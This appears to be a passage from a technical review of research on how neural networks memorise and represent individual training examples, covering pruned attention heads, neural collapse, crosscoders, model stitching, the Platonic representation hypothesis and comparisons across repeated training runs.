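Removing very different sets of heads can also prevent recall. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed attention heads that a model didn't need for ordinary text prediction. In GPT-2-XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion weights, they removed 729 of the 1,200 heads. The model could then continue only 315 sequences exactly for 16 tokens, down from 5,590, while its predictions improved slightly on the articles they had used to choose the heads. Using a different collection of texts to choose the heads gave a different set, but removing that set also greatly reduced recall.

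Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro infer that memorisation is spread across the attention heads. Their results also show that exact recall is fragile. After the removal, the gap between the model's top two next-token scores fell from 7.7 to 3.9 on memorised text, but only from 2.0 to 1.8 on other text. With smaller gaps, some tokens in a long passage are likely to change, and one wrong token is enough to fail the test. A model could therefore fail the test while retaining much of the memory.

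Where researchers find a memory also depends on what they mean by memorisation. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) examined 12 text classification tasks with deliberately wrong labels and found that the layers involved varied by task. Dentan and colleagues found that guessed sequences depended mainly on lower attention layers, whereas recalled ones depended on links between nearby tokens in upper layers. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) found that the parts of a model that start a recitation can also continue it, but that some other parts can only continue it.

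#### Giving each sequence a place

Ghosal and colleagues first tested whether they could remove memorised text after ordinary training. They repeated 100 stories 128 times in a small language model's training data, then tried to erase the stories by switching off the units that seemed responsible for memorising them. Erasing the stories damaged the model's general ability more than erasing random strings of tokens did. They also proved that, in a simplified network, gradient descent reuses general features to memorise a natural sequence, even when separate directions are available.

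Ghosal and colleagues then designed a training method that stores memories in a known location. In each MLP layer, 70% of the units are active for every sequence, and the other 30% form a pool of "memorisation sinks". Each sequence has an identifying number that always switches on the same part of the pool. Training on other sequences changes those units less often, so it is less likely to overwrite what they store about that sequence. Under this method, the model went through smaller cycles of learning and forgetting the story it was shown every 40 steps.

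After training, they switched off the whole pool. The loss on the repeated stories rose from almost zero to about two thirds of the loss expected from a model that hadn't memorised them, while performance on new stories stayed close to that of an ordinarily trained model. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, the method closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. Some of the memory therefore remained in the shared units. Individual sequences can have a fairly stable place in a network, but here the training method assigned them that place.

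### Traces of training order in activations

These experiments test for the content of a passage, but a model might instead keep a trace of when it trained on something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a random alias so that the model couldn't use facts from its earlier training. They divided the people into six groups and trained on one group after another. For each alias, they then prompted the model with a question that had not appeared in training and recorded the activations.

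When Krasheninnikov and colleagues averaged the activations for each group and projected the averages onto a suitable plane, the six averages lay along a nearly straight line in the order of training. A linear probe distinguished aliases in the first group from those in the last with more than 90% accuracy, even for aliases it had not been trained on. When the researchers trained the model again on one of the earlier groups, that group moved to the most recent end of the line. In a model fine-tuned on all six groups mixed together from the start, the probes did no better than chance.

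The trace was still detectable after 30 more passes through the mixed data, which did not reward the model for keeping the groups apart. Newly trained probes reached about 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that gradient descent puts little pressure on the model to remove a distinction that does no harm. A whole-layer score such as CKA could easily miss this distinction, because the plane that best separated the six averages contained only about 1% of the variation in the activations.

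However, the trace contains little information specific to any one alias. It places all the aliases on a shared scale, roughly according to how recently and how much the model trained on each. The direction of this scale was similar in four fine-tuning runs on different data. All four runs started from the same pretrained model, so the direction probably existed before fine-tuning. These results fit the shared-features account better than individual storage.

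Krasheninnikov and colleagues also looked for traces of single training examples. They trained a model in two stages, using every alias in both stages but asking different questions about it in each. They then tested whether a probe could identify the stage in which the model had trained on a particular question about an alias. The probe's accuracy was only about 60%, and the signal disappeared after further training on mixed data.

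## The geometry of representations across checkpoints

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found traces of whole groups of training examples much more easily than traces of single ones. Most research on how representations change during training also looks at many examples together, measuring how widely their representations spread, how many directions they use and which features they share. The results can limit what is possible for a single example's representation, most obviously when training moves the representations of a whole class to one point.

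### Neural collapse

An image classifier can keep training long after it labels every training image correctly. During this period, the last hidden layer's representations of the training images in each class often move closer together until they almost coincide. Papyan and colleagues described this in 2020 and named it neural collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists three other changes that accompany it. The class averages become equally long and equally far apart, the final layer's weights line up with them, and the network in effect assigns each image to the class with the nearest average.

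The usual measure of collapse compares the spread within classes to the spread between them:

NC1 = trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / C

Here Σ_W is the average covariance matrix within a class, Σ_B is the covariance matrix of the class averages, ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse and C is the number of classes. Suppose a layer has one unit, and its activations are 0.9 and 1.1 for two cats and −0.9 and −1.1 for two trucks. The variance within each class is 0.01 and the variance of the class averages is 1, so NC1 is (0.01/1)/2 = 0.005.

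If NC1 were exactly 0 at a layer, all cat images would have the same representation there, and nothing computed from that layer could tell one from another. The network could still store information about individual images in the weights of earlier layers, where Feldman and Zhang's experiment suggests most of the information about memorised images is.

A very low NC1 doesn't guarantee that every image has collapsed, because NC1 is an average and in practice only gets close to 0. Suppose a class has 5,000 images whose average squared distance from the class mean is 0.0001. One image could be about 0.7 from the mean while the other 4,999 coincide.

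### Fine structure inside collapsed classes

The standard theory of neural collapse assumes that the optimiser can freely set each training image's last-layer representation. Under that assumption, the best arrangement depends only on the labels. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether the images also matter by changing the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one version they merged the classes in pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, to make five labels. In another they split each class randomly in half to make 20.

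With merged labels, the representations first formed ten groups that matched the original classes, although the network never saw those labels. After the network fitted the training set, the ten groups moved together into five, and NC1 fell as the theory predicts. But each of the five still contained two smaller clusters, one for each original class, even after 1,000 epochs. Yang and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to divide each group in two and trained a linear classifier on the resulting labels. After they matched the clusters to class names, the classifier got more than 93% of test images right, about as many as a network trained on the true labels.

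The information that survived here was about kinds of image. Yang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified two-layer network, that the hidden units line up better with the centre of each cluster of examples than with the noise that distinguishes one example from another. The shared-features account predicts this.

The randomly split labels are more informative about single examples. Each image was assigned at random to one half of its class, so the network could fit the labels only by memorising one bit about each image. The representations eventually separated into 20 groups, with the two halves of each original class still relatively close. The memorised bit therefore appeared in the last layer as membership of a group of about 2,500 images, and an image didn't need its own direction. Similarly, the mislabelled cat in Network 1 moved in among the trucks.

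Yang and colleagues found the fine structure in ResNet and DenseNet networks, but not in VGG networks. Its strength also depended on the learning rate and weight decay.

Later papers show that collapse is often incomplete. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) argues that many varied classes prevent complete collapse in modern large-scale training. *The Sign Code* (2026) examined networks in which the spread within classes was mostly larger than the spread between them. The classes were still easy to identify from the signs of the activations alone, so a network can separate classes well without erasing the differences between their members.

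It is also unclear how far collapse is specific to training images. Yang and colleagues cite one paper that found it only on the training set and another that found it on new images too. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves that the gap in spread between a class's n training images and all possible images in that class shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If training images collapse further than new ones, an image's distance from its class average is evidence of whether it was in the training set, but not of whether the network can tell it apart from the other training images.

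Representations can keep changing after a perfect fit. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Does Perfect Fitting Affect Representation Learning?*, trained image networks for up to 4,000 epochs at a constant learning rate and used CKA to compare each layer with itself at other epochs. In a vision transformer, the representations changed markedly around epoch 1,000, when the network first fitted all its training images. They were more alike within the periods before and after that point than between them. In a ResNet, the deeper layers changed much more when 20% of the labels were wrong. These scores don't show whether the mislabelled images were the ones whose representations changed.

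### Effective dimension in language models

A language model's representations can't collapse completely. *Linguistic Collapse* explains that full collapse requires the number of classes to be at most one more than the number of units in the layer, equal numbers of examples in each class, and no conflicting labels. For a language model, the classes are the possible next tokens. Pythia-70M has 50,304 outputs but 512 units in its last hidden layer. Some tokens are also far more common than others, and the same words can be followed by different tokens. Researchers therefore ask how many directions the representations use.

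The eigenvalues of the representations' covariance matrix give the variance along each of its main directions. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance in direction i, then

effective dimension = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Three directions with equal variance give an effective dimension of 3. If their variances are 8, 1 and 1, their shares of the total variance are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the effective dimension is about 1.9.

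Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured representation geometry at many checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2 models, using the last layer's representation of the last token in each text. Both families went through three phases. First, while the learning rate was still rising, the representations quickly collapsed onto a few directions, and the models produced repetitive text. The effective dimension then grew two- to threefold, and finally shrank again as variance concentrated in the leading directions. The largest OLMo-2 model they followed, with 7 billion weights, showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training.

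The expansion coincided with a rise in what Li and colleagues call memorisation, which peaked near the end of that phase. Their measure compares the model's probabilities with those of a simple predictor that finds the longest recent string of tokens that also occurs in the training data and counts what followed it. About 72% of these strings were four tokens or shorter. The measure therefore shows how well the model has learned the statistics of short phrases, most of which occur in many documents, so its rise during the expansion doesn't show that the model was making room for individual passages.

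Effective dimension also barely reflects changes to single examples. In the earlier set of 500 cats at (1, 0) and 500 trucks at (−1, 0), it is 1. If training gives one cat a direction of its own by moving it to (1, 1), the effective dimension rises only to 1.008. If a cat and a truck swap positions, it doesn't change, because the eigenvalues don't depend on which example is where. A low value also doesn't rule out individual storage. Henighan and colleagues' network stored each training example at its own corner of a polygon, and a regular polygon has an effective dimension of 2 however many corners it has.

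CKA gives little weight to low-variance directions, but they can matter a great deal. When Li and colleagues removed the ten highest-variance directions from Pythia-1B's representations, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions went from 0.838 to 0.849. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 0.225.

### Crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder identifies individual directions, whereas effective dimension only counts them. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and writes each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Many features respond to a recognisable pattern, such as plural nouns. To compare features across checkpoints, researchers who train a separate dictionary for each one have to work out which features correspond.

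A crosscoder learns one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. In the version that Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, the calculation for an input x is

f(x) = σ(Σₜ Eₜaₜ(x) + b)

reconstruction at checkpoint t = Dₜf(x) + bₜ

Here aₜ(x) is the activation vector at checkpoint t. Training the crosscoder sets the matrices Eₜ and Dₜ and the offsets b and bₜ. The function σ makes most entries of f(x) zero. All checkpoints share the feature strengths f(x), but each has its own direction for each feature, given by a column of Dₜ.

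Suppose a feature has strength 2 for a picture of a cat, and its columns at three checkpoints are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). It contributes nothing at the first checkpoint, (2, 0) at the second and (0, 3) at the third. The feature has appeared by the second checkpoint and turned by 90 degrees by the third. A penalty on strength times column length pushes the column towards zero at any checkpoint where the feature isn't useful.

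#### When features appear, rotate and vanish

Ge and colleagues applied this to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Feature directions before this point were nearly at right angles to those after it, and the later directions rotated slowly. Most of the new features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) came from step 1,000 or later.

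In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared three checkpoints at a time in models with about a billion weights and estimated how much each feature helped the model match verbs to their subjects. In Pythia, early features often detected particular word pieces, such as "-ans", while later ones detected broader categories, such as plural nouns for people. A feature that seems to have vanished at one checkpoint can matter again later. For example, a feature that responded to "man" had 52%, 1% and 46% of its total effect at the three checkpoints.

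Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, used separate dictionaries at seven Pythia checkpoints and matched features that responded to the same tokens. About 50 features in each of two models lasted through most of training. The tokens these features responded to were largely settled by step 1,000, but the features' directions then bore little relation to their final ones. Putting the old directions into the final version of the smaller model raised its loss by 0.96, about as much as removing the features (0.90). However, a rotation of the whole layer would have the same effect, so the result doesn't show that the relations among the features changed.

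He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, fitted a crosscoder to the output weight matrix instead of activations. This matrix has one row for each token and turns the last hidden state into predictions. In three Pythia models, it reorganised most between about steps 512 and 1,600. The histories they found for individual features depended on which checkpoints the crosscoder covered. In Pythia-1B, 24% of features appeared early and then decayed, but leaving out the checkpoints before step 256 reduced this to 0.02%.

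They also found that a model's outputs can lag behind its hidden states. By step 512, a probe could tell with almost perfect accuracy from Pythia-6.9B's hidden states whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, while the model's own choice of verb was no better than chance. This lag complicates estimates of when a model memorised a sequence. The losses on Eichin and colleagues' memorised sequences first separated from those on the controls between steps 256 and 1,000, but some of the timing may reflect when the output matrix learned to express information that the hidden states already contained.

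#### Single examples in a shared dictionary

Most of these features represent general patterns in the language, so their persistence supports the shared-features account. It is weak evidence against individual storage, because a crosscoder is poorly suited to detecting such storage. Devoting a feature to one passage would barely improve a dictionary trained on hundreds of millions of tokens.

The shared feature strengths, f(x), cause another problem because they can't change between checkpoints. If a cat picture's representation moves in among those of trucks, its cat feature should weaken and its truck feature should strengthen. The crosscoder can't show this, so it has to add a special feature for that picture or reconstruct it badly. A special feature is rarely worthwhile, so the movement will probably end up in the reconstruction error. That error isn't small, since the dictionaries trained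 by He and colleagues left 8% to 19% of the variance in the output weights unexplained.

### Opposite trends in OLMo 3 and Apertus

Even for large groups of examples, the geometry can develop differently in different models. The opposite trends that Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad found in two language models come from seven checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and eleven of Apertus 1.0 8B. At each one, they used the same 960 multiple-choice questions from ten subjects. Five subjects, such as anatomy and law, stood for knowledge, and five, such as algebra and formal logic, stood for reasoning. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question and calculated

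separation = squared distance between the two groups' averages / sum of the variances within the groups

If the averages are 1 apart and each group has a variance of 2, the separation is 0.25. It falls if the averages move closer together or the questions within each group spread out.

| First to last checkpoint | OLMo 3 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, knowledge | 0.283 to 0.585 | 0.260 to 0.621 |
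| Accuracy, reasoning | 0.279 to 0.460 | 0.254 to 0.433 |
| Separation | 0.275 to 0.156 | 0.252 to 0.323 |
| Score of a linear probe | 0.814 to 0.849 | 0.790 to 0.795 |

Both models became much more accurate, and a linear probe could distinguish the two groups about as well at the end as at the start. The separation didn't change steadily in either model. Between two stages of Apertus's training, accuracy rose on both kinds of question while separation fell from 0.306 to 0.255.

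The study covers one training run per model, and its error bars show only how much the results depend on the choice of questions. OLMo's checkpoints include a middle stage of training and an extension to longer texts, whereas Apertus's come only from pretraining. We therefore can't tell whether the opposite trends are due to chance, the data or the stages of training.

### The spacing of checkpoints

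Another difficulty is that researchers see only the checkpoints someone saved. In *Mode Dynamics*, Honarvar (2026) studies the path the weights take through training. Honarvar puts the changes between successive checkpoints into a matrix and uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the weights moved most. These directions, called modes, are in weight space, not activation space.

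Suppose a network has two weights, and training moves them from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and then (2, 2). With a checkpoint at every step, the changes are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both directions are equally important. If we save only every second checkpoint, both changes are (1, 1), and the weights seem to move in a single direction, along the diagonal.

Honarvar found a milder version of this in a small transformer trained to continue repeated patterns. He compared the five leading modes from checkpoints 100 steps apart with those from checkpoints spaced further apart. The overlap between the two sets of modes is 1 if they span the same space and 0 if their spaces are at right angles.

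| Steps between checkpoints | Overlap with the modes at 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.850 |
| 500 | 0.743 |
| 1,000 | 0.527 |

The number of modes accounting for most of the change in output was more stable, rising only from 2 to 3 as the checkpoint spacing shrank from 1,000 steps to 100. In Pythia-70M, however, the number of modes needed for 90% of the effect on the output rose from 13 to 21 when the number of checkpoints increased from 51 to 101.

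The number of modes also depended on the task. In small transformers, the effective number averaged 3.8 for copying a token, 11.0 for continuing repeated patterns and 13.0 for memorising random labels. Even memorisation used far fewer modes than there were training sequences in the larger training sets.

### From the population to one example

In Honarvar's results for Pythia-70M, 20 of the 50 modes reproduced about 97% of the variation in how the model's output scores changed over training, but in 128 test passages the reconstructed model never chose the same next token as the real one. The 97% figure covers all 50,304 scores, while the choice of token depends only on which score is highest. The test for verbatim recall requires 32 correct choices in a row, so a description that captures nearly all of the overall change could still miss every memorised passage.

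Population geometry is more useful as a frame of reference. Researchers could fit a crosscoder on other text, then measure how its reconstruction error for one training passage changes after the model trains on that passage. If the error rises more than it does for similar passages left out of training, then training has changed the model's representation of the passage in a way that the shared features don't describe. Repeating the measurement at later checkpoints would show how long the difference lasts.

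## Repeated training runs: whether the same examples end up represented the same way

Measuring an example's representation at later checkpoints can show that it persists, but not that another run would produce the same one. For instance, an example in one of Henighan and colleagues' polygon networks could stay at its corner throughout one run and have different neighbours in the next. A representation could also be reproducible without persisting, if two runs gave an example the same neighbours at step 1,000 and both replaced them with the same new ones by step 10,000.

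Repeated training runs test different things depending on what changes between them. Changing only the starting weights tests whether the data and the training method are enough to determine a representation. Changing the order of the data tests whether it matters when the network saw each example, and changing the data itself tests whether a representation depends on particular examples. For example, if two networks trained on different photographs of cats arrange new cat pictures in the same way, the arrangement can't depend on any one training photograph.

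### Model stitching

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, asked whether successful networks are like snowflakes, each different inside, or like the happy families in *Anna Karenina*, which are all alike. They used model stitching, a test that Lenc and Vedaldi had introduced in 2015. It joins the first layers of network B to the later layers of network A, freezes both parts, and trains a simple layer between them to translate. Then

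stitching penalty = error of the stitched network − error of network A

For several kinds of image classifier, Bansal and colleagues stitched together two networks, A and B, trained from different starting weights. Accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points, wherever they made the join. When B was untrained, accuracy fell much more, especially at later layers, so the translating layer wasn't simply learning the task. They also stitched a network trained with labels to one that had learned its features without labels. Accuracy again fell by at most 3 points, although CKA between the two ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer.

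This is good evidence that separate runs learn compatible features, but not that they store the same examples. Stitching worked about as well when the two networks had no training images in common. It can also work when networks disagree about individual images. Suppose trucks are near (−1, 0) in both networks, and the networks represent three cats as follows:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
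| Cat 1 | (1, 0.3) | (1, 0.3) |
| Cat 2 | (1, 0.2) | (1, −0.5) |
| Cat 3 | (1, −0.5) | (1, 0.2) |
| Average | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

If network A's later layers use only the first unit to tell cats from trucks, they work perfectly when given network B's activations. But the nearest neighbour of cat 1 is cat 2 in network A and cat 3 in network B, and no rotation or reflection makes the two arrangements match.

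### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues made a broader claim in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They proposed that as networks grow and train on more data, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network sees only images and another only text. Part of their evidence came from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more a caption's nearest neighbours in that model matched its image's nearest neighbours in a vision model.

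Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance, which weakened this trend in CKA but not in nearest-neighbour overlap. They then tried a version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances, and it showed no agreement. The models' representations therefore grew more alike in which examples are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. They proposed a weaker hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, and named it after Plato's student Aristotle.

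You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, replied that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore added a global measure that ignores distances. It finds the shortest set of links that connects all the examples, known as a minimum spanning tree, and counts how many links two models share:

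tree overlap = number of shared links / (n − 1)

For the cat at (3, 1), the dog at (1, 2) and the truck at (2, 6), the tree links the cat to the dog and the dog to the truck. Moving the truck to (2, 60) wouldn't change either link. Tree overlap also tended to increase with the models' ability, even after correction for chance, so the agreement isn't only local.

You and colleagues then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that depends on how closely its lengths in the two models, d and d′, agree after rescaling:

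weight = exp(−|ln d − ln d′| / τ)

As they reduced τ, agreement weakened and the trend flattened for both local and global measures. Their strictest setting, τ = 0.0001, is too strict to be very informative, because a length difference of only 0.1% reduces a link's weight to about 0.00005. But the trend had already weakened at less strict settings.

#### Larger collections of examples

Ten neighbours among 1,024 examples are about 1% of the collection, so an example's "nearest" neighbours may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same 1,024 images and captions but searched for their neighbours in collections of up to 15 million. The overlap between an image model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. The lower scores are still well above chance, but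 they mean the two models share very few of an example's closest neighbours. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed about the same.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. For a picture of a car, the vision model might match it to cars in the same pose, while the language model matches captions about the same make of car. However, agreement between two image models or two language models stayed stable as the collection grew. The mismatch between image and language models therefore doesn't mean that two runs of the same model would organise the details differently.

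The Platonic hypothesis is also about inputs in general, whether or not they were in the training set. If models trained on different data converged completely, this would suggest the particular training examples mattered little.

#### A proof for linear networks

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, describe a mechanism that could make separate runs agree. They show that stochastic gradient descent with a small learning rate ε behaves approximately as if it were minimising

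loss + (ε/4) × average squared length of the mini-batch gradient

The extra term can favor some settings over others that give the same output. In the earlier network with output a·b·x, the squared length of the gradient on one example is r²x²(a² + b²), where r is the error. Among settings with ab = 1, this is smallest when a = b. Noisy training restored this balance in that network.

For deep linear networks without weight decay, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang prove that at the lowest point of this modified loss, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of another, up to rotation and overall scale. This holds even if the two networks receive differently transformed versions of the inputs. With weight decay instead of gradient noise, this match no longer holds in general. Their formulas still imply that two runs differing only in their seeds have the same relations between examples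 at a given layer, much as Braun and colleagues found.

The proof doesn't guarantee that an actual run reaches this lowest point. It also doesn't cover memorised exceptions, because a linear network can't store an exception like C.

### Image classifiers that differ only in their starting weights

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues found much less agreement in nonlinear networks (*Individual differences among deep neural network models*, 2020). They trained ten copies of an image classifier on the same CIFAR-10 images in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. All ten had similar accuracy on new images, between 84.4% and 85.9%.

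They then recorded each layer's activations for 1,000 test images, 100 from each class, and calculated the distance between every pair of images. They measured consistency as the squared correlation between two networks' lists of 499,500 distances. The networks were very similar at the first layer, but consistency fell to 44% at the last.

When Mehrer and colleagues compared only the distances between the ten class averages, consistency at the last layer was 88%. Distances between images of the same class were much less consistent. The arrangement of the classes was therefore largely the same across networks, but the arrangement of individual images within each class was not. Similarly, the three cats above have the same average in both networks but different relations to each other.

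These percentages depend on the distance measure. The figures above use one minus the correlation between two activation vectors. With Euclidean distance, consistency was 74% for individual images and 95% for class averages. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised the 44% figure to about 65%, but substantial differences remained.

Changing the starting weights reduced consistency about as much as training on a completely separate set of images from the same classes. Sharing every training image therefore did little to make two networks' representations consistent. This is evidence against the strong form of the individual-storage account, in which each example has a representation that reappears when the seed changes. The evidence isn't decisive, because Mehrer and colleagues measured only test images, and representations may be more consistent for the images the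 networks trained on.

The same experiment also shows that representations can persist within one training run without being reproduced in others. Agreement between networks was highest after the first epoch and then declined. From about epoch 50 until training ended at epoch 350, each network's representations remained similar to its own earlier ones but different from those of the other networks.

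Two runs may also memorise the same unusual photographs, as Feldman and Zhang's runs largely did, but give them different neighbours.

### Ten runs of the same language model

For language models, the best resource for such comparisons comes from van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*. They trained more Pythia models so that there were ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. To compare two runs' answers to multiple-choice questions, they used Cohen's kappa:

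κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two runs would agree on 25% of answers by chance, a κ of 0.5 means that they give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. On two sets of science questions, κ between runs peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, probably because the models started out with the same wrong default answers. It then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there, while each run's answers kept moving closer to its own final answers. Like the image classifiers, the language models each became more stable but did not reach the same result.

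Agreement was better for general properties of language. Van der Wal and colleagues trained new probes for seven properties, including parts of speech and sentiment, and found that the probes performed similarly across seeds. Two of the ten runs of the largest model were less stable, with sudden spikes in loss and lower final accuracy.

The answers are only indirect evidence about representations. If a question is too hard for a small model, two runs may answer it differently even if they represent it the same way.

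Comparing individual training examples across these runs would be difficult. Each seed changed the starting weights and the training batches. The software also shuffled the documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so the training sequences differed from run to run. A researcher would have to follow a passage within a document, and the surrounding text could be different each time.

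### Opposite training orders

Mutlu kept the starting weights the same and changed the order of training. In each of 20 pairs of small image networks, one network trained on the digits 0 to 4 for ten epochs and then on 5 to 9 for ten more, while the other trained on the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, using the same 50,000 images in identical batches.

This final stage matters because a network tends to forget earlier tasks when it trains on a new one. Without it, the two networks would differ simply because they had most recently trained on different digits. Mutlu measured the remaining difference with

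history score = 1 − average CKA over two hidden layers

Sixteen of the 20 pairs met the criterion for matching accuracy within 10,000 updates. At that point their average history score was 0.139 (range 0.103 to 0.212), and the paired networks gave different answers to 3.1% of the test images.

The networks disagreed a lot for how accurate they were. Two networks can give different answers only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates. For all 20 pairs at 10,000 updates, that sum was about 2.9%, and the two networks disagreed on 2.7% of images. They therefore seem to have made most of their mistakes on different images, even though their overall accuracy was almost the same.

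More training did not remove the difference. In a separate experiment with five pairs, the average history score was 0.153 after 10,000 shared updates, 0.163 after 25,000 and 0.190 after 50,000. Five pairs are too few to show that the difference keeps growing, and Mutlu doesn't claim that it does, but there was no sign of the paired networks becoming more alike.

#### Controls

Training on separate groups of digits is unusual, so Mutlu also tried a version in which both stages contained all ten digits. One network trained on upright digits and then on digits rotated by 90 degrees, and the other trained in the opposite order. All five pairs reached matching accuracy, and their average history score was 0.162. The effect therefore doesn't require the two stages to have different labels.

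New linear probes trained on 500 labelled examples per digit were almost equally accurate on both kinds of network. When the probes had only 50 examples per digit, they were about 0.6 percentage points more accurate on the networks that had started training on the digits 0 to 4. Training order therefore had a small effect on how easily a probe could learn the classes from a few examples.

The last control tested whether inactive ReLU units contribute to the effect. A ReLU unit that is off for every input has a gradient of zero, so later training can't adjust its incoming weights. Mutlu replaced ReLU with LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. With the same learning rate for both, the history score after 50,000 updates was 0.155 for ReLU and 0.115 for LeakyReLU. The LeakyReLU score was lower in all five pairs, but the difference was not statistically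 significant by the usual tests. Inactive units may therefore explain part of the effect, but a large effect remained without ReLU.

#### How far the result extends

All of these experiments used small networks and handwritten digits. The main experiment also lacks pairs that trained on the digit groups in the same order but with different shuffles. If such pairs also had a history score of about 0.14, any early difference between runs might be enough to produce the effect, and the order of the digit groups would have no special importance.

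The result is still hard to reconcile with a strong version of the attractor idea. If each training image pulled the network towards one particular representation of that image, 50,000 updates on identical data should have brought the two networks closer together. But a few training images could still have had the same relations in both networks, because the history score averages over test images.

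### Weight directions that keep their starting values

One possible reason why runs stay different is that training leaves parts of the starting weights almost unchanged. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, treat a whole training run as a function that turns starting weights into final weights. Its derivative, the training Jacobian J, describes how a small change δ in the starting weights would affect the final ones:

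final weights after the change ≈ original final weights + Jδ

For a single weight w with the loss ½cw², gradient descent can shrink, preserve or enlarge a change in w, depending on the curvature c. The gradient is cw, so each step with learning rate ε multiplies w, and any change in it, by 1 − εc. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten steps shrink a change to about 11% of its size if c is 2, leave it unchanged if c is 0, and enlarge it about 2.6 times if c is −1.

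In a network with many weights, the singular values of J play the role of these factors. Belrose and Scherlis computed them for a classifier of handwritten digits with 4,810 weights. Roughly 500 directions had singular values well above 1, so training magnified changes along them. About 750 had values below 1, so training shrank changes along them. About 3,000 directions, nearly two thirds of the total, had values extremely close to 1, so training left changes along them almost unaltered.

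The weights from a pixel that is black in every training image are a simple example of such directions. They receive no gradient, so they keep their starting values, and they affect the output only for images in which that pixel isn't black. Similarly, Belrose and Scherlis found that changing the final weights along the 3,000 directions had almost no effect on predictions for ordinary test images, but a clear effect on predictions for random noise or images with inverted colours.

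Training runs with different seeds had substantially overlapping sets of these directions. Shuffling the labels changed the set little, but the set almost disappeared when the researchers trained on random noise instead of digits. The structure of the images therefore largely determines the directions along which training leaves the weights nearly unchanged. The seed determines the weights' values along those directions, so the values differ between runs.

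Training examples probably leave little trace along these unchanged directions. If the network's outputs on ordinary images hardly depend on a direction, each image's gradient has almost no component along it, so gradient descent barely changes the weights in that direction. The differences that Mehrer and colleagues found more likely come from the roughly 500 magnified directions, because small differences between starting weights can grow along them.

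The calculation takes so much computation that it is limited to small networks. Belrose and Scherlis also computed the singular values for an image network with 61,706 weights, and most were again close to 1, but they could not compute the corresponding directions.

### Perturbing the same checkpoint repeatedly

The training Jacobian describes changes made before training starts, but a change made during training can have a different effect. In 2025, Kwok and colleagues slightly changed a network's weights at various points in training and then continued the run. The runs diverged much more when the change came early.

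Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, tested whether the same disturbance at the same checkpoint has the same effect each time. The experiment used a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 97, with 114 checkpoints from 20 runs. At each checkpoint, Truong tripled the weight decay for 200 steps and then restored it. An undisturbed copy trained on exactly the same batches, and the response was the difference between the two copies' test losses, on a logarithmic scale, 500 steps after the checkpoint. Truong repeated this three times per checkpoint, with new batches each time, and calculated

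reproducibility = variance between checkpoints / (variance between checkpoints + variance between repeats)

The variances were 0.133 and 0.009, which gives a reproducibility of 0.934. Reproducibility was 0.59 at 1,000 steps and 0.53 at 2,000 steps. Differences between checkpoints continued to grow, but random differences between repeats grew much faster.

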